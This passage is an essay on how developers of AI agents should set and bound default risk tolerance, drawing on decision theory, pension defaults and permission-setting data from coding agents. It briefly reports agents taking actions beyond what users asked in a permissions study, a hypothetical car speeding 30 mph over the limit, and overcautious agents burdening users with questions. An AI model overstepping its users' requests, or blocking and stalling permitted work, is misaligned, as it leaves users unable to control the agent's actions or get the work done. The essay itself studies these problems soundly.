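| 100 | 12,500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 125,000 | less than 1 in 100,000 |

A user whose agent will meet a hundred such bets over the years is in the same position as the retirement saver. The p-squared user would refuse each bet on its own but values the whole series at about 7,570. The economist Paul Samuelson made this pattern famous, and it is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. So an agent that makes many small choices for the same person has good reason to be bolder than she would be in any one of them, provided she can afford a losing streak.

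The same table applies when a developer considers its users together, except that each of the hundred bets now belongs to a different person. The total is still 93% likely to be positive, but about half of the users lose 750 each, and the winners' gains don't help them. If a cautious user asks why her agent took the bet, the developer can answer that users as a group came out ahead, but she can fairly object that she faced the risk of a single bet.

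Thoma makes the same point in general terms. A shared setting sometimes benefits every user. For example, self-driving cars that coordinate can prevent traffic jams, so each driver has a reason to accept the common rule. But when bets are independent, other people's settings don't affect a user's odds or payoffs, so a risk-neutral default only replaces her choice with one she would have refused.

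The developer could answer the objection by pooling the hundred users' winnings and losses and sharing them equally. Each user would then gain 125 on average, with a 7% chance that everyone loses something and only about a 0.6% chance that they lose more than 100 each. The p-squared user values her share of the pool at about 76, so she would now want the agent to bet. Insurance works in the same way. A developer that wants its agents to be risk-neutral with users' money can therefore make that acceptable to cautious users, but it has to compensate those who lose. Without such a scheme, the 93% chance of an overall gain doesn't benefit the users who lose.

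This also explains why the aggregate view seems more convincing for the rescue center. Suppose the people it serves don't know which accident they will be in, and each is equally likely to be any of the four who might need rescue. The safe policy gives each person a 25% chance of being saved, and the risky policy gives each a 37.5% chance. Since a person is either saved or not, even the most cautious would prefer the higher chance. The policy that is best in total is therefore also the one each person would choose in advance. This isn't true of the coin flip, because every user has an even chance of losing 750 however many others are betting.

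Some arguments for each perspective don't depend on the numbers. Thoma's best argument for taking the user's perspective is that people can reasonably disagree about risk, and companies and governments shouldn't impose one view when they could leave the decision to individuals. Users are also closer to the harm, since they decide to deploy the agent and have to live with what it does. On the other side, the developer decides all the cases at once, and to copy its users' caution it would have to ignore consequences it can plainly foresee. Which users' agents end up in a dangerous situation is also partly luck, which is a reason to hold the company responsible instead of the unlucky users.

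Thoma doesn't think sharing responsibility between developers and drivers avoids the choice between their perspectives. If cautious cars cause more deaths in total, it seems unfair to blame a developer who faithfully copied drivers' judgments. It also seems unfair to blame drivers when risk-neutral cars often save nobody though they could have saved somebody, since the drivers would never have chosen that. She leaves open which perspective is right and suggests it may vary with the context. For an agent that handles its user's own money, where nobody else shares the losses, the user's perspective is the better one to use.

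### When everyone prefers the option that does no more good

Even if all hundred users share the p-squared user's attitude to risk, the decision depends on whether the developer applies that attitude before or after adding up their results. If it values the bet for each user and then adds up those values, the bet is worth about −313 to each of them and the agents refuse. If it adds up everyone's winnings first and then applies the attitude to the total, the hundred bets together are worth about 7,570 and the agents accept.

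Mogensen argues that respect for people's risk attitudes requires valuing each person's prospects first. In his example, Afryea and Beom-seok have the same wealth, get the same benefit from money, and have the Allais preferences. Someone must choose between two gambles for them, and a draw from 100 numbered tickets decides what each receives.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
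| Gamble E: Afryea | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F: Afryea | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble F: Beom-seok | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Gamble F gives Afryea a sure $1 million, which she prefers to Gamble E, where she has a 1% risk of getting nothing. F gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million, which he prefers to the 11% chance of $1 million he has in E. Both therefore want F, but whichever ticket is drawn, the two gambles pay the same sums and differ at most in who gets which. Total welfare is the same either way, so someone who cared only about how good the outcome was would have no reason to prefer F. Mogensen concludes that the reason to choose F must be respect for the two people, a reason that doesn't fit with consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes matters.

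Pettigrew replies that a decision-maker must justify to people the choice of a risk function, but not each decision that follows from it. On this view, someone who aims at the greatest total welfare and applies Afryea and Beom-seok's shared risk attitude to that total has done enough. Mogensen answers that this would be a poor defense to offer them. The total is the same under both gambles, so *any* risk function would permit E, and appealing to their shared attitude doesn't take account of what they want. Mogensen seems right, since a company that applies its users' caution only to its overall results hasn't been cautious for any of them.

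The conflict becomes sharper when people have different attitudes to risk. Simon Blessenohl argued in 2020 that anyone who chooses for such a group faces a dilemma. As *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarizes it, sometimes every available act is either one that everybody disprefers or one that is sure to turn out worse than some other act. A simple coin flip can produce such a case, for example when a cautious user values an even chance of 1,000 at 250, a bold user values it at 600, and the same coin decides any gamble.

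| | Heads: cautious user, bold user | Tails: cautious user, bold user |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 480, 1,000 | 480, 0 |
| Plan Y | 1,000, 500 | 0, 500 |

Both users prefer Plan X. The cautious one gets a sure 480 instead of a gamble worth 250 to her, and the bold one gets a gamble worth 600 to him instead of a sure 500. But Plan Y pays out 20 more in total whichever way the coin lands. On heads, it leaves the two users with 1,000 and 500 instead of 1,000 and 480, and on tails with 500 and 0 instead of 480 and 0. Someone who looked only at the final sums, without knowing who received which, would always choose Y.

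Plan X is what happens when each agent follows its own user. A developer that respects users' attitudes must therefore accept results that look slightly worse on its dashboards every time. This seems worthwhile, since neither user wants the arrangement that produces the extra 20.

Cibinel (2024), in *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, considers a choice between two medicines for two patients. One will fully cure one patient and leave the other ill, with a coin flip deciding which. The other will partly cure both. Respect for the patients' choice favors the first medicine if both are bold and want it, and the second if both are cautious. The patients' possible levels of welfare are the same in both cases, so something besides welfare must affect which result is better. Cibinel shows that theories that accept this either neglect welfare in an important way or give some people's welfare priority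 over others' because of their risk attitudes, even in choices that involve no risk. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* reports a related impossibility and notes that it matters especially when some people's preferences are unknown, as they usually are to a developer.

Cibinel restricts the argument to people who are rational, have the same evidence and know what is good for them. Real users often misjudge the odds. If they all refuse a bet because they wrongly think it usually loses, their agreement is a much weaker reason to refuse it, and the developer should tell them the odds before deferring to them.

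### Choosing without knowing who you are

Perhaps the developer could choose a fair default by imagining that it might be any of its users. Buchak uses a version of this idea, the veil of ignorance, to argue about how to distribute benefits. People behind the veil don't know who they are, assume an equal chance of being each person, and take the most cautious attitude toward risk that is still reasonable. They would choose policies that give extra weight to the interests of the worse off.

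For the coin flip, the veil of ignorance supports the individual user. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the hundred users still has an even chance of losing 750, however well the group does. If she is as cautious as she can reasonably be, she gives an even chance of doing better a weight of one-sixth, which makes the bet worth about −458 to her. She would accept it only if the developer pooled the results.

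However, the method can give strange advice when people's results are connected. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, shows this with two people, Cat and Dan, who are equally cautious. Each gives the worse of two equally likely results three times the weight of the better one. Nebel applies the same weights to people, so the worse-off person's welfare counts three times as much as the better-off person's. The three plans below come from a larger comparison, with the letters changed and a coin flip standing for two equally likely states of the world.

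| | Heads: Cat, Dan | Tails: Cat, Dan | Value to Cat | Value to Dan | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 38 | 26 | 30 |
| Plan 2 | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 32 | 32 | 30 |
| Plan 3 | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

Behind the veil, a person treats being Cat or Dan, on heads or tails, as four equally likely results and picks Plan 3. But Cat and Dan would both prefer Plan 2, and Plan 1 leads to a better distribution than Plan 3 however the coin lands, scoring 32 against 31 under the weights that Buchak's approach supports. Choosing behind the veil therefore leads to a plan that fails on both counts, while other methods fail on only one. This happens because the veil removes information about which results go together and who receives them.

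Blessenohl's result concerned people with different risk attitudes. Nebel shows that unanimous preference and better results can conflict even when everyone has the same risk attitude, so a developer couldn't avoid the conflict by persuading all its users to adopt one. Nebel takes this as a reason not to rely on the veil, rather than as a refutation of Buchak's theory of individual choice. Buchak defends the veil as a way to make choices justifiable to each person, and that defense is awkward if the veil can select an option that every person would reject.

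In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) criticizes a different step, the assumption of an equal chance of being anyone. To use this assumption, people behind the veil must know how many of them would end up in each social position under every principle they consider. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this, because it depends on labor markets, technology, culture and what individuals want from work. Buchak has replied that even if such facts are morally irrelevant, they wouldn't bias anyone's judgment, so there is no reason to hide them. Weithman answers that impartiality isn't enough, because people who choose principles of justice based on how their society happens to work can't use those principles to criticize how it works.

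His conclusion covers only the basic structure of society, meaning its main political and economic institutions. He allows that Buchak's method may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources. A default for a shopping agent is narrower still. A developer can use its records to estimate how many users would gain or lose if an agent took more risk when booking flights, but it could hardly do the same for thirty years of pension saving.

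Weithman's worry about taking present facts as given still partly applies here. If many users are cautious for the same reasons as the street trader, the developer would have to revisit the default as their circumstances changed, and shouldn't present it as the attitude to risk that suits people in their country.

### Asking the public

A developer can ask people what they would choose instead of trying to imagine it. The best-known attempt to do this for machines that make risky decisions is the Moral Machine, an MIT website that collected judgments from people all over the world between 2016 and 2020. Visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't avoid killing someone. The researchers hoped the answers would help them program such cars. But as Thoma points out, the scenarios contained no uncertainty, whereas a real car can only estimate how others will move. The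 answers therefore don't show how much risk people want a car to take. She adds that people's judgments may be unreliable when they have never had to think about such situations.

Later projects have collected people's views on language models. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people around the world rank possible answers from its models, compared the rankings with its Model Spec, and changed parts of the document as a result. The Community Alignment dataset contains nearly 200,000 comparisons of model answers, made by people in five countries. Global Dialogues, a series of surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, asks people in dozens of countries what they hope for and fear from AI.

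These projects make it plausible that a developer could consult people in many countries about a default, but the answers collected so far are of little use for setting one. How someone ranks two replies in a chat, or how much she says she trusts AI, doesn't show what sure sum she would accept instead of an even chance of winning 1,000. To learn that, the developer would have to ask about gambles with stated odds, and would face all the difficulties of measuring attitudes that way.

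Recruiting enough participants needn't be a serious obstacle to setting a single default. If people's prices for the 1,000 gamble typically lie about 200 from the average, a random sample of 1,000 people would estimate the average to within about 12 in most cases. The same sample spread evenly over 60 countries would include only about 17 people from each, so the estimate of a country's average could be off by 100. A bigger problem is that people who answer online surveys may not resemble those who don't, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

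Public input also can't decide whether an agent stands in for one user or for all of them, because whoever words the question has already assumed an answer. People may choose to save one person for certain when they consider a single rescue, but choose the gamble when they consider a hundred. Thoma notes that even parties who negotiate over a design must first agree on how to frame the decision. A survey could at least show the difference by asking each person about the bet that wins 1,000 or loses 750, first as one bet for herself, then as a hundred bets for herself, then as one bet each for a hundred strangers. Each version would state who keeps the winnings and who pays for the losses.

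## One default, country defaults or a menu

A developer could set a separate default risk tolerance for each country, or offer everyone a short menu such as "careful", "balanced" and "bold". How much either option would improve on a single global default depends on how much people's risk tolerance differs between countries rather than within them, and on how many people open the menu.

### The mismatch each design leaves

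Suppose users' certainty equivalents for an even chance of 1,000 follow a bell curve with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 200. The typical mismatch is the square root of the average squared distance between each user's figure and the agent's setting. This root-mean-square measure counts one mismatch of 200 as heavily as four of 100. With a single default of 400, the typical mismatch equals the standard deviation, 200.

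Country defaults remove the variance that lies between countries. In the Global Preference Survey that is 9% of the total, so the typical mismatch falls from 200 to 200 × √0.91, or about 191, a cut of about 5%. Noise in people's answers makes the benefit look smaller than it is. If half the measured variance is noise within countries, differences between countries make up 18% of the true variance. The typical mismatch then falls to 200 × √0.82, or about 181, a cut of about 9%. Both figures assume that the developer knows every country's average exactly.

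On a bell curve, the best menu of three has one setting at the average and one 1.224 standard deviations to either side, which here means 155, 400 and 645. If everyone picks the nearest setting, 46% of users take 400 and 27% take each of the others. Each setting is then the average of the people who use it, so the variance removed equals the variance of the settings across users, which is 0.54 × 1.224², or 81% of the total. The remaining 19% gives a typical mismatch of 200 × √0.19, or about 87, a cut of 56% from 200.

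The menu does nothing for people who ignore it. If a random fifth of users choose correctly and the rest stay at 400, the remaining variance is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.19 = 0.838, and the cut in standard deviation shrinks to about 8%.

| Design | Typical mismatch | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One default | 200 | – |
| Country defaults, 9% of variance between countries | 191 | 5% |
| Country defaults, 18% of variance between countries | 181 | 9% |
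| Menu of three, everyone chooses correctly | 87 | 56% |
| Menu of three, a random fifth choose | 183 | 8% |
| Menu of three, the fifth furthest from the average choose | 133 | 34% |

The last row shows that the menu's benefit depends heavily on who chooses. The menu can provide much of its benefit when only a fifth of users choose, if the default fits those users worst. If choosers are a random sample, the menu reduces mismatch more than country defaults do once 11% of users choose, or 22% on the larger estimate of country differences. A developer could also offer a menu around each country's default, which would cut the mismatch by about 13% if a random fifth of users chose.

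### How firmly people keep defaults

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared people who got an option unless they declined it with people who got it only if they asked. Making the option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effect varied greatly across datasets. It was clearly positive in 46, indistinguishable from zero in ten and clearly negative in two. Defaults worked better for consumer decisions than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, and users would often see an agent's default setting as both.

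Journals tend to publish striking results, which can inflate an average like this one. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found signs that some studies with *large* effects were missing. Filling the gaps raised their estimate to 0.80. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed a different and broader collection, the 447 effects in a 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues. That meta-analysis covered "nudges", changes in how choices are presented that leave every option open. Adjusting for publication bias cut the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. The plausible range for each of these two adjusted estimates includes both zero and values above 0.4.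 For financial decisions of all kinds, they found strong evidence that the average effect is zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes that correction in turn, pointing out that 91% of the estimates in the collection are positive. The correction methods assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average, so an average near zero implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired. Those studies may exist, but a few strong effects and many weak ones would produce the same pattern without them. In the same models, the nudges that work in the intended direction still have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44.

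The dispute has limited relevance for a developer. Everyone involved agrees that effects differ widely, so an average over cafeterias, organ donation and energy contracts can't predict what users of a particular agent will do. The studies also compare uptake under two defaults, whereas a developer calculating the mismatch needs to know what share of users will leave the setting alone.

### How often users change an agent's settings

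The most relevant figures come from coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, which at the time required users to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in. Selection may explain some of the difference, since people who dislike working this way probably quit long before their 750th session.

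By June 2026, Claude Code users commonly departed from its default permission settings, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had described earlier that year as "purposefully conservative". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Anthropic published these figures to justify a new default, under which an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. In August, it changed the default for most individual and team plans but kept the settings of users who had pinned their own.

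These numbers contradict the common belief that most people never change a setting. *The Default Is the Decision* (Safahi, 2026) states that belief without supporting data. If 62% of users chose correctly from a menu of three, the typical mismatch would fall by about 29%. But programmers are unusually comfortable with settings, and the old default interrupted them dozens of times a day. An agent that takes a sure 300 over an even chance of 1,000 doesn't interrupt its user, who then has no reason to look for the menu. Users are therefore probably much less likely to change a default for risk attitude than a default for permissions.

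Permission to act is also different from a risk attitude, and users may change a setting without having a considered preference. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, which could reflect trust, harmless requests or fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Their decisions depended on what the action could affect, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. The paper advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. If a developer changed its default to match the settings experienced users end up with, the new default might reflect their fatigue.

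### Pension funds for people who don't choose

Pensions are a better guide to settings that people don't notice. When some members of an investment-based pension scheme never pick a fund, somebody has to decide how much risk to take with their money. *Design and Implementation Issues in Swedish Individual Pension Accounts*, a study hosted by the US Social Security Administration, discusses the pension version of the developer's question: whether a fund for people who don't choose should minimize risk or aim for higher but riskier returns. Sweden, Britain and the United States have given different answers.

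| | Who set the risk | Risk for a young saver | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | A state agency, under a legal mandate | Entirely in shares, with leverage | The rest of the public pension is safe |
| Britain (Nest's original design) | The scheme's trustee | Low at first, then higher | Early losses might put people off saving |
| United States (401(k) plans) | Employers, guided by a federal rule | Mostly shares | Cash grows too slowly over a career |

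Sweden's default is the riskiest. Savers pay 2.5% of their wages into the "premium pension", and if they don't choose a fund, the money goes to a portfolio called Såfa, run by the state agency AP7. Until a saver is 55, all of her money is in a leveraged global share fund that normally moves 1.25 times as much as the market. A 40% fall in share prices would cost her about half of her pot. AP7 rates the portfolio for savers under 55 at level 6, which it describes as very high risk. From 56, it gradually moves her money into bonds and similar investments, until only a third is in shares at 75.

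AP7 defends this by pointing to the rest of the public pension, not by arguing that Swedes are bold. Another 16% of wages goes into the "income pension", which follows the growth of Swedish incomes, and AP7 says the two together have a moderate risk level of 3. A person with a secure income can reasonably take a risk that would be reckless on its own, as the square-root user could once she had 10,000 in the bank. This argument will weaken as the premium pension makes up more of the total. The premium pension takes only 13.5% of contributions, but in its annual report, *Års- och hållbarhetsredovisning 2025* (2026), AP7 expects it to provide 35–40% of the public pension for Såfa savers once the system has matured.

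Very few AP7 savers choose a level of risk other than the default. AP7 offers a menu of three other portfolios, called Cautious, Balanced and Offensive, which had 10,738, 17,968 and 16,531 savers at the end of 2025. The default, Såfa, had 5,816,484, so fewer than 1% of savers in the four portfolios had used the menu. This count leaves out people who chose private funds, some of whom must have wanted more or less risk. Still, if only this share of an agent's users chose from a menu, the menu would cut the typical mismatch by about 0.3%.

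When the system launched in 2000, it had a default fund but also nudged savers to choose for themselves, according to *Nobel Prize winner Richard Thaler on Choice Architecture in Pension Systems*, from the Stockholm School of Economics. In *When Nudges Are Forever*, Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018) followed all 7.3 million savers from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the design's effects seem to last nearly two decades, "if not forever", though they warn against generalizing. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*, the choice of almost 900 funds may have overwhelmed people and made the default more attractive. An agent with three settings wouldn't overwhelm users this way.

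Savers who stayed in the default fund, AP7, have done well so far. They earned an average of 11.0% a year from 2000 to 2025, weighted by the amount invested, against 3.4% for the income pension, despite losing 10.5% in 2011 and 9.5% in 2022. European Pensions' *Just 13% of self-select savers in Sweden's premium pension system outperform AP7* reports a Swedish Pensions Agency finding that only 13% of people who chose their own funds beat the default over the long term, and that people who switched funds more often earned less. In 2025, about half of those who chose their own funds beat the default.

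None of this proves that the level of risk was right. Share prices rose strongly over the period, and a different 25 years could have made the same default look like a poor choice. A cautious saver who picked a steadier fund and earned less may have got what she wanted. AP7 itself lowered the portfolio's risk in the three years to 2020, which softened the fall at the start of the pandemic, according to the pensions magazine IPE. IPE has also covered an official report that found the design due for change, and the complaint that phasing out risk with age leaves savers with lower pensions.

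Britain worried more about how savers would react. Nest, the scheme the government set up for automatic enrolment, originally put its youngest members in lower-risk investments for a few years, because its research suggested that early losses might drive them to stop saving. More than nine in ten members have stayed in its default funds. The caution probably cost young members some growth, though only on small early balances, and it may have been worthwhile if it kept them contributing. An agent's developer could likewise justify extra caution on a new user's first few errands if early losses might drive the user away.

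Default investments in American retirement plans began cautiously and have become less so. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. As *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) recounts, 86% joined, compared with 50% when employees had to sign up. But the company's default was a money market fund, about the safest and slowest-growing investment available, and most of the automatically enrolled employees left their money there. In 2007 the Department of Labor wrote a rule that protects employers from liability for losses if they use certain default funds. Funds that adjust their mix of investments as the employee ages qualify, while a fund that only preserves capital qualifies for just the first 120 days. Age-based funds have since become the usual default. The federal government's employee plan kept government securities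 as its default until 2015, when it made age-based funds the default for new civilian employees.

In all three countries, the people in charge started from how long the money would be invested, what other income people would have, and what might make them give up, rather than surveying savers' risk attitudes and taking the average. This approach suits a pension better than an ordinary errand, because a pension has a clear purpose that nearly everyone shares. It also suggests a different basis for country settings from the one in the mismatch table.

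### The case for country settings

A country default can be based on a country's institutions rather than on assumptions about its people's character. A traveler with a legal right to a refund needs less protection from a cancelled trip, and a worker with good unemployment insurance can better afford a bad month. Sweden's pension default follows this logic. The six-country comparison, in which people chose riskier options where the welfare state was more generous, is also consistent with it. An agent can look up refund rules without assuming anything about its user's temperament.

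The statistical case for country defaults is stronger in some countries, where they would cut the typical mismatch by more than 5%. If a country's average is 500, half a standard deviation above the world's, a global default of 400 leaves its users with a typical mismatch of about 215. A default of 500 would reduce that to 191, a cut of 11%. The benefit also depends on what the setting controls. In the 30-country student experiments, about 30% of the variation in loss aversion lay between countries. If the setting controlled how heavily an agent weighs losses against gains, country defaults would cut the typical mismatch by about 16%.

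Country defaults also work for people who never open a settings page, which in Sweden's case is nearly everyone. A single global default may mostly reflect the countries where the agent has the most users, so it isn't neutral. Someone in Lagos could reasonably ask why her agent should handle her money according to the average risk tolerance of a group made up largely of Americans and Europeans.

### Who loses from a country setting

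Nearly half the people in a typical country would be worse off with a country default than with a global one. If 9% of the variance lies between countries, a typical country's average is about 0.3 standard deviations from the world's. On the 1,000 gamble, such a country might average 460 when the world average is 400. Raising the default from 400 to 460 to match the country's average gives a better match to people whose own figure is above 430 and a worse one to everyone below it. With a standard deviation of 191 within the country, about 44% of people are below 430.

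The charge of stereotyping is strong here, because the developer would be treating each user as a specimen of her nation on weak evidence about her. The same reasoning would support defaults based on age and sex, which also predict risk attitudes a little. Few women would accept an agent that takes fewer chances because they are women, and it is hard to see why being Japanese is a better reason. A defender can correctly answer that any default imposes some average on people who don't share it. But a global default doesn't depend on beliefs about people of the user's nationality, so she has less reason to find it insulting.

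A country default can leave a minority within that country worse off as a group. Suppose a regional or ethnic minority averages 340 in the country with an average of 460. The group's average is 60 away from the global default but 120 away from the country default. The country's overall figures could still improve, so a developer that checked only national results would miss the harm.

Under country defaults, it is unclear which country should count for a migrant. A woman who grew up in Nigeria and works in Germany has a German address and bank card, perhaps a Nigerian passport, and a phone set to English. If risk attitudes come mainly from safety nets and income, Germany is the better guess, but if they come mainly from parents, Nigeria is. Researchers could test this with existing data, because the Gallup poll that included Falk and colleagues' survey also recorded people's migration background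 and country of origin. A rule based on location would make her agent bolder during a holiday in Lagos and more cautious when she returned to Germany, which it shouldn't do.

Language is easier to detect than a user's origin, but it is a worse guide to risk tolerance. English is an official language in Nigeria and the everyday language of most Americans, and Spanish is spoken in Spain, part of cautious Western Europe, as well as in most of Latin America. Many people also write to agents in a second language. Still, an agent may have different defaults in different languages without its developer having chosen them, as GPT-4o's much lower figure for Nanjing under Chinese instructions suggests. A company that wants one default has to test its agent in every supported language to find out whether the agent has one.

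The data on countries may not be good enough to set country defaults. A country default reduces the mismatch only if the developer's error about the country's average is smaller than the country's distance from the world average. For the United States, the survey and the paid experiments differ on whether to raise or lower the default. Developers have good reason to adjust for a country's refund laws and insurance, but the evidence on its people's average risk tolerance is too weak to justify the harm of adjusting for it.

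### Having users choose at first use

A developer could require every user to choose a risk tolerance at sign-up, with no option selected in advance. *The Limits of Defaults* describes an experiment on organ donation in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when that was the default and 42% when the default was not to donate. Of those who had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. Asking them directly showed that a default of not donating would have misrepresented a large share of them.

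A question about risk attitude is harder to answer than a yes-or-no question about donation. Suppose everyone picks from the menu of three using a self-assessment with a reliability of 0.61, which is typical for self-ratings. Their answers would then correlate with their true attitudes at √0.61, or 0.78. The remaining variance would be 1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.78 × 0.81, or about 0.55, and the typical mismatch would fall by 26%. That is less than half the 56% reduction if everyone chose correctly, but about three times the reduction if only a random fifth did. The 26% estimate is probably too optimistic, because self-ratings hardly predict how people choose between gambles.

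People may also decline to decide. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested advance choices with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third first set rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

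The third group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions until later. Its members saw about 11 requests, compared with 18 for people who approved every action, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. People in this group had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Choosing rules in advance hadn't made them firmer about refusing requests later. The experiment was about permissions and lasted one imaginary day, so it can't show how people would use a risk setting over months. But it gives a developer little reason to expect a sign-up question to settle much.

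Asking people to choose at sign-up is a problem partly because they know least then about what the agent does well. Claude Code's users changed how much freedom they gave it as they gained experience. A single answer at sign-up also can't capture preferences that depend on the case. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarizes a study by Wu and colleagues in which 203 Americans decided what data a future assistant could share with which apps. People differed widely from one another, and the same person would allow an app to use her location for one purpose and refuse it for another.

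Asking users for permission every time doesn't solve the problem either. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. It found that the commercial agents mostly offer constant requests, and that the only alternative is AI guardrails, which users can't always control.

A developer could instead have the agent wait until the user first faces a decision that depends on her risk tolerance, and ask about that decision. "This ticket costs 50 more but you can cancel it. Which would you like?" is easier to answer than "How much risk do you want to take?", and the user can see what she is choosing. The agent could then offer to remember the answer for flights and check again after a few trips. Some users will still click whatever closes the window, so the agent will need a default for them.

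## How wide the permitted range should be

Whatever the default is, some users will want a different risk tolerance, and a developer has to decide how far from the default they may go. This depends mainly on who would bear the losses if things went badly.

Suppose an agent can take a bet with an even chance of winning 1,000 or losing 400. If its user keeps the winnings and pays the losses, she gains 300 on average, and whether the agent should bet depends on her attitude to risk. If her flatmate pays the losses instead, she gains 500 on average and he loses 200. Even a keen gambler would refuse his side of the bet, because it offers an even chance of losing 400 and no chance of winning anything. Her risk tolerance can justify risking her own money but not his. Risking his money would require his consent, fair payment, or an arrangement that benefits him too.

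Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Driving is such a system. Drivers endanger one another and pedestrians, but nearly everybody benefits from being able to travel. However, it is hard to see what a pedestrian gains when one driver chooses to go faster.

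Limiting how risk-tolerant a setting may be won't always protect other people, because a cautious setting can endanger them too. In one of Clatterbuck and colleagues' examples, a passenger is very risk-averse about being late, and the self-driving car calculates that the surest way to arrive on time is to drive 30 mph over the speed limit. To prevent this, the developer has to limit what the car may do, regardless of the passenger's attitude to risk.

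### Recklessness, negligence and care

Clatterbuck and colleagues base a developer's obligations on the duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. The British case *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the classic statement of this duty, extends it to anyone whom a person's actions closely and directly affect.

A developer that releases a "bold" setting without finding out what it does is negligent. If the developer knows from testing that the setting often empties people's accounts and releases it without adequate precautions, the developer is reckless.

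Clatterbuck and colleagues model the track records that developers could publish on the American rule that retirement plans must show each fund's returns over one, five and ten years next to a market benchmark. An AI travel agent's record could include the percentage of flights its users missed and the average time they spent in airports.

The paper doesn't offer a general threshold for recklessness. Driving 30 mph over the limit is reckless, but 15 mph over is harder to judge. Users who choose a setting after seeing its track record take on some of the responsibility, though only for risks they bear themselves.

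The duty of care doesn't clearly favor a narrow range. If a user cares about risks in themselves, refusing her the setting she wants also harms her. If her attitude to risk is only a means to other goals, a limit that prevents large losses is easier to defend.

### Limits for the user's own good

Clatterbuck and colleagues consider a financial assistant so risk-seeking that it puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets or fashionable cryptocurrencies. They suggest that developers might have paternalistic reasons not to offer it, but acknowledge that this is controversial.

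Adults can already buy lottery tickets, and a company that stops its agent from buying them for users substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The company may do this in almost every country at once, although nobody voted for it and it knows less about users' lives than they do. A tenant who can pay the rent only by gambling would lose his home under a rule that always required the safe option. People who run into a limit may also switch to an agent with fewer safeguards.

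The developer can reply that it isn't forbidding anything, since a user whose agent won't buy the tickets can still buy them herself, and the effort gives her a chance to reconsider. An agent can also spend an afternoon repeating a bet that a person would make once. Suppose a user has 1,000 and her agent finds a bet with an even chance of gaining 50% of the stake or losing 40%. The average gain is 5% of the stake, so a risk-neutral agent takes it every time.

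| Stake in each of 100 bets | Average final sum | Median final sum | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything she has | 131,500 | 5 | 14% |
| A quarter of what she has | 3,460 | 1,860 | 69% |

If she stakes everything once, the most she can lose is 400. If her agent keeps staking everything, she will probably lose nearly all her money, because the huge average comes from a few very lucky runs. A cap on the stake protects her without making the agent less willing to accept a good bet.

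The case for paternalism is therefore strongest when a standing setting lets an agent make large or repeated bets that its user hasn't considered, and much weaker when the user knows the odds and has decided on a particular gamble. For example, a developer can prevent agents from gambling a tenant's rent money without his approval, whatever the settings, and still let him approve a single gamble that might save his home.

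### When an agent is too cautious

Excessive caution also has drawbacks. An agent that asks twenty questions a day, each taking a minute to answer, takes about 122 hours of the user's time a year. If one question in a thousand prevents a loss of 100, an hour of answering saves the user 6 on average. She may also stop reading the questions, in which case they no longer prevent losses.

Asking users for approval can also shift the blame without reducing the risk if they lack the time or information to refuse. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian while a test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising it. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted Vasquez only 0.2 seconds before impact. American accident investigators named her distraction as the probable cause but also criticized Uber's safety culture.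 Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to avoid liability by asking for approval at the last second.

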